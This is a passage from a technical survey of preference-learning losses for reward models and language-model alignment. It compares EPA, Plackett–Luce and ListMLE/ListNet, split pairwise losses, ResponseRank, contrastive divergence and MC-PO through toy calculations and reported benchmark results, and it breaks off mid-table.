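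The objective in this proof is −Σ_y p(y|x) log q(y|x), where q is the fitted distribution. It contains the true probability of every response, so it assumes unlimited data. Pairwise training also has a unique solution if the data cover every pair of responses. On a finite dataset, the new model can fail in the same way as the old one. If each response has its own free reward and the only observed response to a prompt is C, the likelihood keeps rising as r(C) goes to infinity, so it has no maximum. The new model still has the full likelihood's advantage of lowering the rewards of unobserved responses.

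The choice of observed response also matters. Hong and colleagues use the preferred response in each pair and argue that it is a good approximation because only finitely many texts could be better. But the formula for p(y|x) has no base distribution. If annotators compare draws from π_ref in the toy case, the winner is A, B, C or D with probability 0.385, 0.360, 0.235 or 0.020, respectively. Fitting the infinite preference model perfectly to these winners would give A the highest reward and C the third highest.

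### The EPA loss and its negatives

Since nobody can compute the infinite sum, Hong and colleagues train with a loss that they call energy preference alignment (EPA):

L_EPA = −log [ exp(r̂(x,y_w)) / ( exp(r̂(x,y_w)) + Σ_strong exp(r̂(x,y_l)) + Σ_weak exp(r̂(x,y′)) ) ].

Strong negatives are rejected responses to the same prompt. Weak negatives are responses to other prompts in the training batch, so they require no extra data collection. With one strong negative and no weak ones, EPA is equivalent to DPO.

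The loss has no correction for noise probabilities. The strong negatives don't need one because the annotator chose among responses that were already provided, which is also why EPA avoids the mistake about A and C. The weak negatives are drawn from the overall distribution of responses, as in mutual information estimation. Training the policy on weak negatives alone would reward responses for being specific to their prompts, so a wrong answer on the right topic could still get a high reward.

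With a finite list, the loss no longer determines a unique policy. Suppose the lists for a prompt contain A, B, C and some weak negatives, but never D. As with DPO, a policy can scale down the probabilities of all the listed responses by the same factor and give the freed probability to D without changing the loss. The weak negatives never win, so if each response's reward could vary independently, minimising the loss would push theirs towards minus infinity. Their terms would then vanish, leaving the DPO loss with the same reward gaps between A, B and C. Any benefit to other responses must therefore come through the network's shared parameters. Hong and colleagues describe the weak negatives as a regularisation term added to DPO.

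They do offer a theorem that the error of a list loss vanishes as the numbers of observed responses and negatives both go to infinity. It requires negatives made by randomly perturbing the observed response in a particular way and then reversing the perturbation. EPA's negatives are rejected and mismatched responses, which aren't made this way, so the theorem doesn't cover EPA. The preprint's abstract claimed that EPA's approximation error almost surely vanishes with enough negatives. The abstract of the version published at ICML (Hong and colleagues, 2025) omits this claim and presents EPA as an adaptation of an existing objective.

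### EPA against DPO

Hong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback with β = 0.01. They report scores on MT-bench and AlpacaEval 2.0. In AlpacaEval 2.0, GPT-4-turbo compares the model's answers to 805 prompts with its own, and the length-controlled win rate adjusts for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Training | Strong negatives | Weak negatives | Win rate, length-controlled (%) | Win rate, raw (%) | MT-bench |
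|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | – | – | 8.16 | 5.47 | 6.44 |
| DPO | 1 | 0 | 17.43 | 15.24 | 7.55 |
| Weak negatives only | 0 | 2 | 9.37 | 6.74 | 6.57 |
| EPA | 1 | 1 | 21.14 | 20.55 | 7.29 |
| EPA | 1 | 2 | 19.20 | 19.26 | 7.71 |
| EPA | 1 | 6 | 16.63 | 15.78 | 7.57 |
| InfoNCA | 3 | 0 | 17.30 | 16.25 | 7.50 |
| EPA | 3 | 2 | 22.03 | 21.44 | 7.58 |
| EPA | 3 | 8 | 24.54 | 23.75 | 7.19 |

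In the main comparison, which uses one strong and two weak negatives, EPA beats DPO by 4.0 points in raw win rate, by 1.8 points after adjusting for length, and by 0.16 on MT-bench. The length-adjusted lead is modest, since the standard error of a single win rate near 20% on 805 prompts is about 1.4 points if every judgement is a win or a loss. Hong and colleagues also used MT-bench to pick each method's best checkpoint, and using two weak negatives gave the best MT-bench score of the numbers they tried.

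The results for EPA fit regularisation of the pairwise loss better than an increasingly close approximation to the ideal model. If EPA worked by approximating the full likelihood, more negatives should help. With one strong negative, however, increasing the number of weak negatives from one to six lowered the adjusted win rate from 21.14% to 16.63%, below DPO's. With three strong negatives, the setting with the highest win rate had the lowest MT-bench result. Weak negatives alone barely improved on supervised fine-tuning, as expected if they mainly teach relevance.

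When Hong and colleagues varied β, EPA also reached higher rewards than DPO at large KL divergences from the reference policy, but the two were indistinguishable at small ones. DPO's MT-bench results fell quickly after the first epoch, while EPA's peaked at the end of the second and declined more slowly. A much simpler change to DPO, adding a constant margin to the rejected response's implicit reward, raised its adjusted win rate to 22.33%, above EPA's 19.20%, without any weak negatives. With the same margin, EPA reached 23.00%, so its lead over DPO shrank to 0.7 points. EPA also needs more memory and computation for each update.

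## Losses on full rankings

EPA and the other one-from-a-list losses use only which response in a list comes first. When an annotator ranks four responses, losses on full rankings also use the order of the other three.

### The Plackett–Luce likelihood

The Plackett–Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best response on the list, then the best of those left, and so on, each time with probability proportional to exp(r). If y₁, …, y_K are the responses in order from best to worst, the ranking has probability

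P(y₁ ≻ y₂ ≻ … ≻ y_K | x) = Π_{k=1}^{K} [ exp(r(x,y_k)) / Σ_{j=k}^{K} exp(r(x,y_j)) ].

With K = 2 this is the Bradley–Terry model. In the toy case, the ranking C, B, A, D has these factors:

| Choice | Responses left | Denominator | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | A, B, C, D | e² + e¹ + e⁰ + e⁻¹ = 11.475 | 0.644 |
| B | A, B, D | e¹ + e⁰ + e⁻¹ = 4.086 | 0.665 |
| A | A, D | e⁰ + e⁻¹ = 1.368 | 0.731 |
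| D | D | e⁻¹ = 0.368 | 1 |

The product is 0.313. This is the most probable of the 24 possible rankings, but annotators who follow the model would produce a different ranking about 69% of the time.

Each denominator sums only over the responses remaining on the list, so computing the loss takes just K evaluations of the reward network and does not require Z(x) or the probabilities under π_ref. As with pairs, the loss does not determine the reward of any response outside the list.

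Ranking more responses still leaves the absolute level of the rewards undetermined. Adding 5 to all four rewards multiplies the numerator and denominator of every factor by e⁵, so the likelihood stays at 0.313. Rankings do carry information about the size of the gaps between rewards, since annotators are more consistent when the gaps are large. Zhu and colleagues note that one can divide all rewards by a temperature, which they set to 1. The unit of reward is therefore a convention, since doubling every reward and the temperature together leaves the likelihood unchanged.

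A single ranking can't determine the size of the gaps between rewards. Doubling the rewards in the toy case raises the likelihood of the ranking C, B, A, D from 0.313 to 0.660, and tripling them raises it to 0.860. If each response has its own free reward, the likelihood approaches 1 as the gaps grow and has no maximum. Ford's condition fails here, as it does for a single comparison, so finite gaps require either a regulariser or rankings that disagree.

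### ListMLE and ListNet

ListMLE, a loss from research on ranking search results, is the negative logarithm of the Plackett–Luce likelihood of the observed ranking. With the true rewards, the loss for the ranking C, B, A, D is 1.16. The gradient at each stage has the same form as in ranking noise-contrastive estimation, with the chosen response in place of the observed one. If all four rewards start equal, a gradient step of size η on this ranking changes the rewards of C, B, A and D by 0.75η, 0.42η, −0.08η and −1.08η. D's reward changes the most because the annotator passed over D three times.

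If annotators follow the Plackett–Luce model, ListMLE recovers their rewards up to an additive constant per prompt, given enough rankings. The expected loss is lowest only when the fitted probability of every ranking matches the true one. Each response's probability of being ranked first then matches too, and because that probability is proportional to exp(r), the fitted and true rewards can differ only by a constant.

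ListNet takes a different target. It needs a number sᵢ for each response, such as a rating, which it turns into a probability of coming first:

qᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ), L_ListNet = −Σᵢ qᵢ log[ exp(r(x,yᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(r(x,yⱼ)) ].

For one list, the ListNet loss is lowest when r equals s plus any constant. ListNet therefore reproduces the gaps between the scores it is given, whether or not those gaps are right. InfoNCA has the same form, with ratings divided by α as the targets and implicit rewards in place of r.

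When only rankings are available, the developer has to invent the target scores for ListNet. With targets of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for first to fourth place, ListNet recovers the true gaps exactly from the ranking C, B, A, D, but only because the true rewards in the toy case are also one unit apart. If annotators instead produce all 24 rankings with their Plackett–Luce probabilities, the best fit gives A, B, C and D rewards of 0, 0.64, 1.18 and −0.67, where the true ones are 0, 1, 2 and −1. The fit preserves the order because a response with a higher reward is more likely to rank near the top, but it gets the gaps wrong, and a different spacing of the targets would change them.

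Under the Plackett–Luce model, minimizing either ListMLE or ListNet recovers the correct order of rewards, but when ListNet's targets are made from ranks, only ListMLE recovers the correct gaps between them. ListNet has the practical advantage that its minimum occurs at finite rewards even with one ranking per prompt.

### Splitting a ranking into pairs

Developers can also split a ranking of K responses into K(K − 1)/2 pairs and apply the ordinary pairwise loss, as Zhu and colleagues note OpenAI did for InstructGPT. This works because, under the Plackett–Luce model, response i ranks above response j with probability σ(rᵢ − rⱼ), regardless of the other responses. Each pair therefore follows the Bradley–Terry model, so the true rewards still minimize the expected pairwise loss.

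However, the pairs are not independent. An annotator who ranks C above B and B above A must also rank C above A, but the split loss counts this third result as independent evidence. In the toy case, multiplying the six pairwise probabilities for the ranking C, B, A, D gives 0.289 instead of 0.313. Over all 24 rankings, these products sum to 0.72. The other 28% of the probability goes to sets of results that no ranking can produce, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A.

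If all the responses are equally good, a ranking of four carries, in large samples, as much information as 3.83 independent comparisons spread evenly over the six pairs. The Plackett–Luce likelihood uses all of it, while splitting the ranking into pairs uses the equivalent of 3.6 comparisons. For a ranking of nine, which has 36 pairs, the figures are 12.3 and 10.8. Splitting therefore needs about 6% more rankings for the same precision with four responses and 14% more with nine. Error bars that treat all the pairs as independent are much too narrow.

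Zhu and colleagues prove that, for linear rewards, both estimators converge and the full likelihood has the smaller variance as the number of rankings grows. Their error bounds for finite data instead favor split pairs, because the bound for the full likelihood contains an extra factor of K². They attribute this factor to a loose proof, and their simulations support that explanation. The simulations used random three-dimensional features, 10 to 500 rankings, and annotators who followed the Plackett–Luce model exactly. As the data grew, both errors shrank and the full likelihood became the more accurate estimator, with a larger advantage for nine responses than for four. Zhu and colleagues restrict the theory to short lists because people struggle to compare many items at once, citing a recommendation of no more than seven.

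### From a good fit to a good policy

Neither estimator protects a policy from responses that the data cover poorly. Zhu and colleagues' four-response example, in which one unlucky comparison misleads the policy, carries over because a pair is a ranking with K = 2. They call their more cautious estimate pessimism. For a single prompt with features φ(x,y), it amounts to choosing the response with the highest

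r̂(x,y) − c √[ (φ(x,y) − v)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (φ(x,y) − v) ].

Here Σ measures how much the compared responses differ in each direction of feature space, averaged over all pairs in the rankings. The square root is large when y differs from a reference point v in a direction that few comparisons cover. The constant c sets the amount of caution, and a small λ ensures that the inverse exists. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v.

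They simulated the four-response example 100 times at each of several sample sizes between 10 and 500. As the sample size grew, the error in the estimated reward gaps shrank as expected, but the policy that maximised the estimated reward did not improve. The pessimistic policy did improve, although it used the same estimated parameters.

This penalty may not be computable for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues regard the usual KL penalty as a rough substitute. But the KL penalty depends on a response's probability under π_ref, and a probable response can be unlike anything the annotators ranked.

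### Sorted lists in robot control

Rankings also affect which comparisons a developer collects. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) builds rankings from pairwise judgements. Its method, LiRE, inserts each new item into a sorted list, using binary search to choose which items to compare it with. Items judged equally good share a place. The items were short clips of simulated robot movements, and the judgements came from each task's true reward.

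With 500 judgements, LiRE built five lists and derived about 11 pairs per judgement, but the lists covered only about 250 clips. Choi and colleagues trained a reward model on the pairs, then used it to train a robot policy. Across eight tasks, policies succeeded 40.4% of the time on average when the reward model was trained on independent pairs and 45.9% when it was trained on pairs from sorted lists. When they replaced exp(r) with r in the Bradley–Terry formula, the averages were 53.7% and 74.8%.

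Replacing exp(r) with r, which is kept positive, makes the probability that one clip beats another r₁/(r₁ + r₂). Multiplying all rewards by a constant now leaves the loss unchanged, but adding a constant changes it. For whole clips, the probability model is still Bradley–Terry with log r as the reward, so the energy is −log r. The policy trains on r rather than log r, which widens the gaps between good clips. Part of the advantage over exp(r) came from short training. After 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300, sorted lists with exp(r) reached 74.6%, against 81.0% with r.

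Choi and colleagues also compared the pairwise loss with a listwise one on the same sorted lists. The table shows the average success rate over six runs, in percent.

| Task | Listwise, 500 judgements | Pairwise, 500 | Listwise, 1,000 | Pairwise, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press button | 53.1 | 67.2 | 55.7 | 83.1 |
| Close box | 55.1 | 51.5 | 68.1 | 89.1 |
| Turn dial | 63.9 | 79.1 | 68.2 | 76.9 |
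| Sweep | 99.5 | 77.5 | 99.1 | 75.9 |
| Press button, with wall | 17.7 | 79.1 | 23.9 | 81.5 |
| Sweep into hole | 63.5 | 49.1 | 62.6 | 57.7 |
| Open drawer | 98.6 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.7 |
| Pull lever | 84.5 | 95.7 | 83.8 | 99.5 |
| Average | 67.0 | 74.8 | 70.1 | 82.9 |

They conclude that the pairwise loss is more stable and usually better. With 500 judgements, it did better on five of the eight tasks, but nearly all of its average lead came from the task with a button behind a wall. Without that task, the listwise loss averaged 74.0% and the pairwise loss 74.2%. The listwise results also varied less between runs on six of the eight tasks. The evidence for the pairwise loss is stronger with 1,000 judgements, where it did better on six tasks, varied less on five, and led by 6.4 points even without the wall task.

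Success on the wall task is also a poor guide to how accurately a loss recovers the reward. A policy trained on the task's true reward succeeded only 56.3% of the time, compared with 79.1% for one trained on the learned pairwise reward.

The listwise loss that Choi and colleagues tested was ListNet with targets made from ranks, not the Plackett–Luce likelihood (ListMLE). They began by comparing two distributions over all possible rankings, but found that this took too much computation because the number of rankings grows factorially. ListMLE avoids this problem because it computes the probability of only the observed ranking. Their targets were also evenly spaced, so the loss did not distinguish narrow gaps between neighbouring places from wide ones. The experiment therefore favours splitting rankings into pairs over one version of ListNet, but it did not test ListMLE.

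Sorted lists improved results even though the loss stayed pairwise. In a small test, one of the paper's authors gave 200 judgements for each collection method. Using exp(r), success rose from 38% with independent pairs to 78% with sorted lists. Using r, it rose from 43% to 91%. However, sorting requires judgements to be made one at a time, so annotators can't work on the same list in parallel, and it assumes that preferences are transitive.

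### Plackett–Luce against split pairs

In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) made the comparison missing from LiRE's experiment by training one reward model on the Plackett–Luce likelihood of each ranking and another on the same kind of ranking split into pairs. A vision-language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, produced the rankings by ordering images of a simulated robot arm by progress on a task. They tried lists of three, four and five images on three tasks, with four rankings per training round and five runs per setting. The table gives the final success rate in percent. Its first row is a baseline in which the vision-language model compared one pair at a time, so the two losses coincide.

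| Images per query | Drawer: Plackett–Luce | Drawer: split | Door: Plackett–Luce | Door: split | Button: Plackett–Luce | Button: split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89 | 89 | 39 | 39 | 38 | 38 |
| 3 | 74 | 83 | 40 | 44 | 22 | 36 |
| 4 | 86 | 84 | 48 | 52 | 41 | 45 |
| 5 | 81 | 89 | 54 | 47 | 26 | 7 |

Split pairs did better in six of the nine matched comparisons, averaging 54% against 52% for Plackett–Luce. None of the differences is reliable. The largest, 26% against 7% on the button task, had a p-value of 0.045 before correction for the nine comparisons and 0.405 after. Katkuri and colleagues treat it as a hint that keeping the full ranking helps with longer lists. They also describe Plackett–Luce as competitive because at least one list length did well on every task, but picking the best of three lengths after seeing the results biases the comparison in its favour.

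The experiment was too small to test the efficiency theorem. Standard errors were as large as 22 points, while the full likelihood is expected to reduce the variance of the estimated rewards by a few percent. Five runs would be unlikely to detect that difference.

The number of images per query made little difference either. A ranking of five images contains ten pairs, but querying the model about single pairs worked about as well, with an average success rate of 55% over the three tasks. Katkuri and colleagues had anticipated that longer lists might include images too similar for the model to order. Policies trained on the true reward reached 100% on the door task and 88% on the button task, so better rewards would have helped on both. On the drawer task, cutting the feedback to one ranking of three images per round lowered success to 49% with Plackett–Luce and 55% with split pairs, and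 each method failed completely in at least one run.

Other evidence is mixed too. Katkuri and colleagues cite work by Lee, Yi and Oh in which splitting took less computation and performed better in experiments than Plackett–Luce on the same rankings. They also cite Xu and Kankanhalli's proof that the Plackett–Luce model is less sensitive than Bradley–Terry to small changes in near-certain preferences, which favours the full likelihood. For lists of about four items, splitting loses little in theory and nothing measurable in these experiments, so there is no strong reason to avoid it.

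### Ranking comparisons by strength

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) applies the Plackett–Luce model to comparisons instead of responses. An annotator may have a slight preference in one comparison and an overwhelming one in another, but a plain choice records both in the same way. ResponseRank therefore uses side information about preference strength, such as how quickly the annotator chose or how many annotators agreed.

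1. Group comparisons within which the side information means the same thing, for instance all those by one annotator, since some people are slower than others.
2. Within each group, rank the comparisons from the strongest preference to the weakest.
3. Give each comparison the strength s = r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l), and add an artificial last item, the anchor, with strength 0.
4. Minimise the negative Plackett–Luce log-likelihood of the ranking, with s in place of r.

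Suppose the comparisons are ranked with C over D first, C over A second, B over A third and the anchor last. With the true rewards, their strengths are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The likelihood is 0.313, the same as for the ranking of the four responses, because the strengths have the same gaps as the rewards 2, 1, 0 and −1.

The anchor fixes the strengths on an absolute scale, because adding a constant to all of them would change their distance from zero. To fit the ranking well, a preferred response must also have the higher reward. But each strength is a difference between rewards, so adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt still has no effect. For a single comparison, the likelihood is the Bradley–Terry probability, exp(s)/(exp(s) + 1) = σ(s), so comparisons without side information can go into the same training run as groups of one.

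This loss is unusual because the comparisons it ranks may come from different prompts. If an annotator preferred C to B on one prompt more strongly than they preferred any response over another on a second prompt, the loss favours a larger reward gap on the first prompt. This directly addresses the need for a stable reward scale across prompts, as long as the side information is good.

The loss does not generally reproduce the Bradley–Terry gaps. Suppose all comparisons have a true gap of 1, annotators choose accordingly, and the loss ranks the comparisons two at a time in random order. The best-fitting common gap is then about 0.63. Uninformative rankings act as a regulariser that shrinks the gaps.

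Kaufmann and colleagues first tested ResponseRank on synthetic data with simulated response times. Besides accuracy, they measured the correlation between the true and learned sizes of reward gaps, ignoring which response had the higher reward. This correlation measures scale separately from order, which few reward-model experiments do. ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry baseline with 61% to 83% of the data, depending on how noisy the choices and times were. Shuffling the response times removed much of the benefit.

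They then trained reward models for text on MultiPref, a dataset in which four annotators judged each pair of responses, and repeated every configuration 30 times. Results differed greatly between the strength signals.

| Strength signal | Result on RewardBench 2, compared with Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|
| Agreement among the four annotators | 3.0 points higher |
| Stated strength, slight or clear | 0.6 points higher, not statistically significant |
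| Response time | No useful gain |

With annotator agreement as the strength signal, ResponseRank needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the baseline's final result. The baseline did not use this signal, so the gain comes from the extra information as well as from the loss. A fairer test of the loss would compare it with a Bradley–Terry model fitted to all four votes. Response times may have failed as a signal because MultiPref's annotators also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, which obscured how long the choice itself took.

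Random strength rankings of size two also beat the main baseline on held-out MultiPref pairs, though not on RewardBench 2. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this to regularisation, which is consistent with the shrinking gaps. Training the baseline for two passes over the data instead of three also improved its MultiPref accuracy, so overfitting was probably part of the problem. In four simulated control tasks, the more accurate reward models generally led to better policies, but many of the differences were within the margin of error with five runs per setting.

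## Contrastive divergence

If a response is missing from every ranked list, no ranking loss acts directly on its reward. Contrastive divergence generates its own negatives by starting at an observed response and moving towards responses to which the current model assigns high probability. Hinton (2002) introduced it in *Training Products of Experts by Minimizing Contrastive Divergence* for models in which even the derivatives of the normalising constant are hard to approximate.

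### A short chain from the data

For a prompt x and an observed response y₀, one update works as follows.

1. Start a Markov chain at y₀.
2. Run it for k steps, often only one, with a transition rule that preserves p_θ, so that a response drawn from p_θ still follows p_θ after a step.
3. Lower the energy of y₀ and raise the energy of y_k, the response where the chain ends.

The likelihood gradient raises the energy of samples from p_θ, and drawing those samples would require a Markov chain long enough that its starting point no longer matters. Contrastive divergence starts the chain at the data. This makes a short chain easier to justify because, as Olmin and colleagues point out, observed responses should lie close to the model's high-probability regions, increasingly so as training succeeds.

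A simple transition rule for text draws a proposal y′ from π_ref, accepts it with probability min(1, exp(r(x,y′) − r(x,y))), and otherwise keeps the current response y. The rule uses only the difference in rewards, so it does not require computing Z(x).

In the toy case with r(D) wrongly set to 5, suppose the observed response is C. One step of this chain ends at C with probability 0.772, B with 0.110, A with 0.068 and D with 0.050. An update of size η therefore lowers r(D) by only 0.050η on average, compared with 0.754η for a full likelihood update. The difference shrinks slowly as the chain gets longer.

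| Steps k | Probability that the chain ends at D |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.374 |
| 50 | 0.729 |
| Unlimited | 0.754 |

### The term that the update drops

Hinton's method has its own objective. Let p_k be the distribution of responses after k steps from the data distribution p_d. The contrastive divergence is

CD_k = KL(p_d ‖ p_θ) − KL(p_k ‖ p_θ),

which measures how much closer to the model the chain moves the data. Both divergences contain log Z(x), so it cancels when one differentiates:

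∇CD_k = Σ_y p_d(y|x) ∇E(x,y) − Σ_y p_k(y|x) ∇E(x,y) − Σ_y ∇p_k(y|x) log[ p_k(y|x) / p_θ(y|x) ].

The first two terms give the update above. The algorithm drops the third, which arises because changing θ also changes p_k, the distribution of the chain's samples. This term is zero when p_k equals p_θ, which happens if the chain is very long or the model already matches the data.

Dropping it does less harm than one might expect. If every response has its own free reward, the updates average to zero only when k steps of the chain leave the data distribution unchanged. If the chain can eventually reach every response from every other, p_θ is the only such distribution, so the model must match the data. With unlimited data from π*, the updates would therefore average to zero only at the true rewards, up to a constant, even with k = 1.

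When a network can't represent the data distribution exactly, the approximation it learns depends on the Markov chain used in training. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hinton (2005), in *On Contrastive Divergence Learning*, found that the estimates are biased in general but that the bias is typically very small. They suggested using contrastive divergence to get close to the maximum likelihood solution, then finishing with slower maximum likelihood training. They studied random fields, which are much simpler than neural reward models over text.

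### Regions the chain never visits

The point where training settles is an average over unlimited data and is of little use for predicting how long training takes to get there. A chain that starts at the observed response and replaces one token per step can change at most ten tokens in ten steps. Training therefore doesn't directly correct a bad response further away than that, no matter how low its energy is.

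Contrastive divergence also cannot determine the relative reward levels of regions that the chain never moves between. Suppose the chain moves between A and B and between C and D, but never from one pair to the other. Adding 5 to the rewards of both C and D does not change the probability of any move the chain can make, so the update stays the same. The same happens when comparisons fall into groups with no comparisons between them. If the chain does cross between regions, but rarely, the data determine their relative level, but training corrects it very slowly.

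Persistent chains reduce the dependence on the starting point because they keep running from one update to the next instead of restarting at the data. Tieleman and Hinton (2009), in *Using Fast Weights to Improve Persistent Contrastive Divergence*, describe Tieleman's earlier finding that a small set of such chains produced better learning. In the toy case, if the energy barely changed, a persistent chain taking one step per update would have about a 37% chance of being at D after ten updates. Once there, it would stay for 61 steps on average, and each update during that time would raise D's energy.

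Persistent chains still have to keep up with the changing model, a problem Cuin and colleagues address with reweighting. They also do not guarantee steady improvement. *Weighted contrastive divergence* cites work in which both ordinary and persistent contrastive divergence steadily lowered the likelihood during training. To remedy this, it proposes weighting negative samples by their relative probability within the batch.

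### How much the chain costs in accuracy

*The Convergence of Contrastive Divergences* (Yuille, 2004) gives early conditions under which the algorithm converges to the optimum. *Near-Optimality of Contrastive Divergence Algorithms* (Glaser, Huang and Gretton, 2025) gives the sharpest recent results. The analysis assumes that the model is correctly specified and that its energy is linear in the parameters, as when a developer trains only the last layer of a reward model on fixed features.

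Their argument sets two forces against each other. The negative log-likelihood is convex in this setting, with a curvature of at least μ, so gradient descent pulls the parameters towards the truth with a strength of at least μ times their distance from it. The short chain adds a bias, but the chain starts at the data, so this bias also shrinks as the model approaches the data distribution. It is at most α^k σC times the same distance, where σ measures the spread of the features, C converts a parameter error into a difference between distributions, and α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of an initial error that can survive one step of the chain. If

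α^k σC < μ,

the pull wins. With suitable step sizes, the error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n observations, each used once. An earlier analysis had guaranteed only n^(−1/3). To cut the error tenfold, the older bound requires a thousand times as much data and the new one a hundred times.

Averaging the parameters over the training run gives a stronger result if the chain length k also grows with log n. The mean squared error is then eventually at most four times the Cramér–Rao bound, which maximum likelihood attains with plenty of data. Longer chains reduce the bias but do not remove this factor, because using a single endpoint to represent the whole model adds variance at any k. When training reuses a finite dataset, as it normally does, Glaser and colleagues prove a slightly slower rate, √(log n / n), under further conditions.

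These guarantees depend heavily on α. If σC/μ is 100, the condition requires 7 steps when α = 0.5 and 459 when α = 0.99. For D in the toy case, with proposals from π_ref, the corresponding factor is 0.934. Glaser and colleagues warn that several separated regions of high probability can bring α close to 1, and that C may be very large. A fully trained neural network also lacks the convexity that offsets the bias.

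### Why text is a hard place to run a chain

For images, a common transition rule changes the pixel values slightly in the direction that lowers the energy and adds noise. A sentence cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts because its tokens come from a fixed vocabulary, so the chain must make discrete edits or propose whole responses.

Exactly resampling one token requires evaluating the energy of the response with every possible token in that position, which takes up to 50,000 evaluations of the reward network for a vocabulary of 50,000. Proposing a single replacement takes much less computation, but most replacements damage a good response, and the chain rejects them.

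Larger changes require the chain to pass through bad text. Turning a coherent argument for "yes" into one for "no" takes many token changes, and the half-edited versions contradict themselves. If one such version has an energy 20 units higher, including the penalty for its low probability under π_ref, the chain accepts a direct move to it about twice in a billion attempts. Good responses to open-ended prompts therefore form the kind of separated regions that bring α close to 1.

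Drawing whole proposals from π_ref avoids these barriers but requires generating a complete response at every step. It also has the same weakness as importance sampling, since a response that π_ref produces once in a million attempts takes a million proposals to find on average. Persistent chains also suit reward models poorly. Each prompt has its own distribution and needs its own chain, so training for two passes over a dataset updates each chain only twice.

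Despite these obstacles, models trained this way have been competitive on text, according to Glaser and colleagues. But the obstacles do explain why the preference-learning version uses a very restricted chain.

### Ranking estimation as a one-step chain

One transition rule for contrastive divergence starts with an observed response y₀, adds M draws from a noise distribution, and picks one of the M + 1 responses with its softmax probability from ranking noise-contrastive estimation. Olmin and colleagues note that this rule is valid because it preserves p_θ. A single step gives a contrastive divergence update, and averaging that update over the random pick gives exactly the gradient of the ranking loss. Averaging lowers the variance because it uses all the candidates instead of one random pick.

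Conditional noise-contrastive estimation also uses a one-step chain, creating each negative by randomly altering the observed response. *Contrastive Divergence Learning is a Time Reversal Adversarial Game* (2020) describes contrastive divergence as an adaptive version of this method, in which the negatives change with the model so that they stay hard to tell from the data.

This view changes the advice on choosing noise. Gutmann and Hyvärinen recommended noise that resembles the data, whereas Olmin and colleagues conclude that it should resemble the current model. The data and the model coincide at the end of training but can differ greatly before then. With r(D) = 5 in the toy case, D would make up less than 1% of noise matching π* but 75% of noise matching the model, so only the latter would expose the mistake quickly.

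### MC-PO's likelihood and its kernel

*Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, by Zhuotong Chen and colleagues at Amazon, applies these ideas to choosing rejected responses. Datasets often contain several candidates per prompt, and developers usually pick the rejected one at random or take the lowest-rated one. The paper's method, MC-PO, picks the rejected response with a Markov chain step.

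The model it fits is

p_θ(y|x) = μ(y|x) exp(r̂(x,y)) / Z_θ(x), with r̂(x,y) = β log( π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ),

where μ is the distribution that supplied the candidates. Training minimises the negative log-likelihood of responses from π*, for which preferred responses stand in. Estimating Z_θ(x) from the preferred response and one other candidate gives the DPO loss. On this reading, a rejected response is a sample for estimating the normalising constant.

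The likelihood fits p_θ to π*, but the model that answers prompts is π_θ, which equals p_θ only in special cases. If μ = π_ref and β = 1, then p_θ is π_θ, and its normalizing constant is 1 and does not need to be estimated. For other values of β, a perfect fit makes π_θ proportional to π_ref exp(r/β²), whereas π* is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). In the toy case with β = 0.5, the fitted policy would give C a probability of 0.964 instead of 0.750, although the order of the implicit rewards would still be correct.

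MC-PO's kernel, or transition rule, has three steps:

1. Take the preferred response y₀ and L candidates from μ.
2. Give each response the weight wᵢ = exp(r̂(x,yᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(r̂(x,yⱼ)).
3. Draw one response in proportion to the weights and use it as the negative.

In practice the candidates are responses already in the dataset, so training doesn't generate new ones. Selection favours hard negatives, which have high implicit rewards under the current policy. These also produce larger updates, because the DPO gradient is proportional to the probability that the current model gives to the wrong choice.

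MC-PO can select only candidates on its fixed list, so it can't select D if D is not there. Each draw uses the same weights whichever candidate the chain starts from, so a thousand steps over one list are equivalent to a single step. Zhuotong Chen and colleagues propose longer chains as future work, but these would help only if each step had fresh candidates.

Selection is also weak early in training. At the start, π_θ equals π_ref, so every implicit reward is zero and the kernel picks uniformly at random. With the paper's β of 0.01, a candidate's log-ratio must be 100 nats higher than another's for it to be 2.7 times as likely to be chosen.

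The loss then uses the implicit reward a second time. Contrastive divergence would raise the energy of the selected response with full weight. MC-PO puts that response into the pairwise logistic loss, which weights it again. The effect is easy to calculate for β = 1, observed responses from π* and a very long list from π_ref. The pairwise loss recovers the log-ratio of the observed responses' distribution to that of the negatives. Here the negatives follow π_ref exp(r̂)/Z_θ, so at the resting point

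r̂ = r − r̂ + constant, and hence r̂ = r/2 + constant.

The learned gaps are half the true ones, so the learned values in the toy case are 0, 0.5, 1 and −0.5, up to a constant. This is the bias from uncorrected hard negatives discussed earlier with Zhang and Stratos. It preserves the order, but MC-PO is better described as ranking estimation with hard negatives than as an accurate estimate of the likelihood gradient.

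### What hard negatives gained

In their main experiments, Zhuotong Chen and colleagues used Nectar, a dataset with seven ranked responses per prompt from several language models. They treated the top response as the preferred one and removed the second-ranked response to reduce noise. For the baselines, they drew a rejected response at random from the rest. In a further experiment, they started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had it generate its own six responses to each prompt.

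The table gives percentage win rates against GPT-4, as judged by Mistral-Large-Instruct-2407, with the standard deviation over three runs. CPO is a variant of the pairwise loss that drops the reference policy and adds a term for imitating the preferred response. OnMC-PO is the online version of MC-PO.

| Starting model and benchmark | DPO | CPO | NCA | MC-PO | OnMC-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-SFT, AlpacaEval | 25.07 ± 6.81 | 24.27 ± 0.39 | 17.30 ± 0.37 | 30.86 ± 0.91 | 30.52 ± 0.24 |
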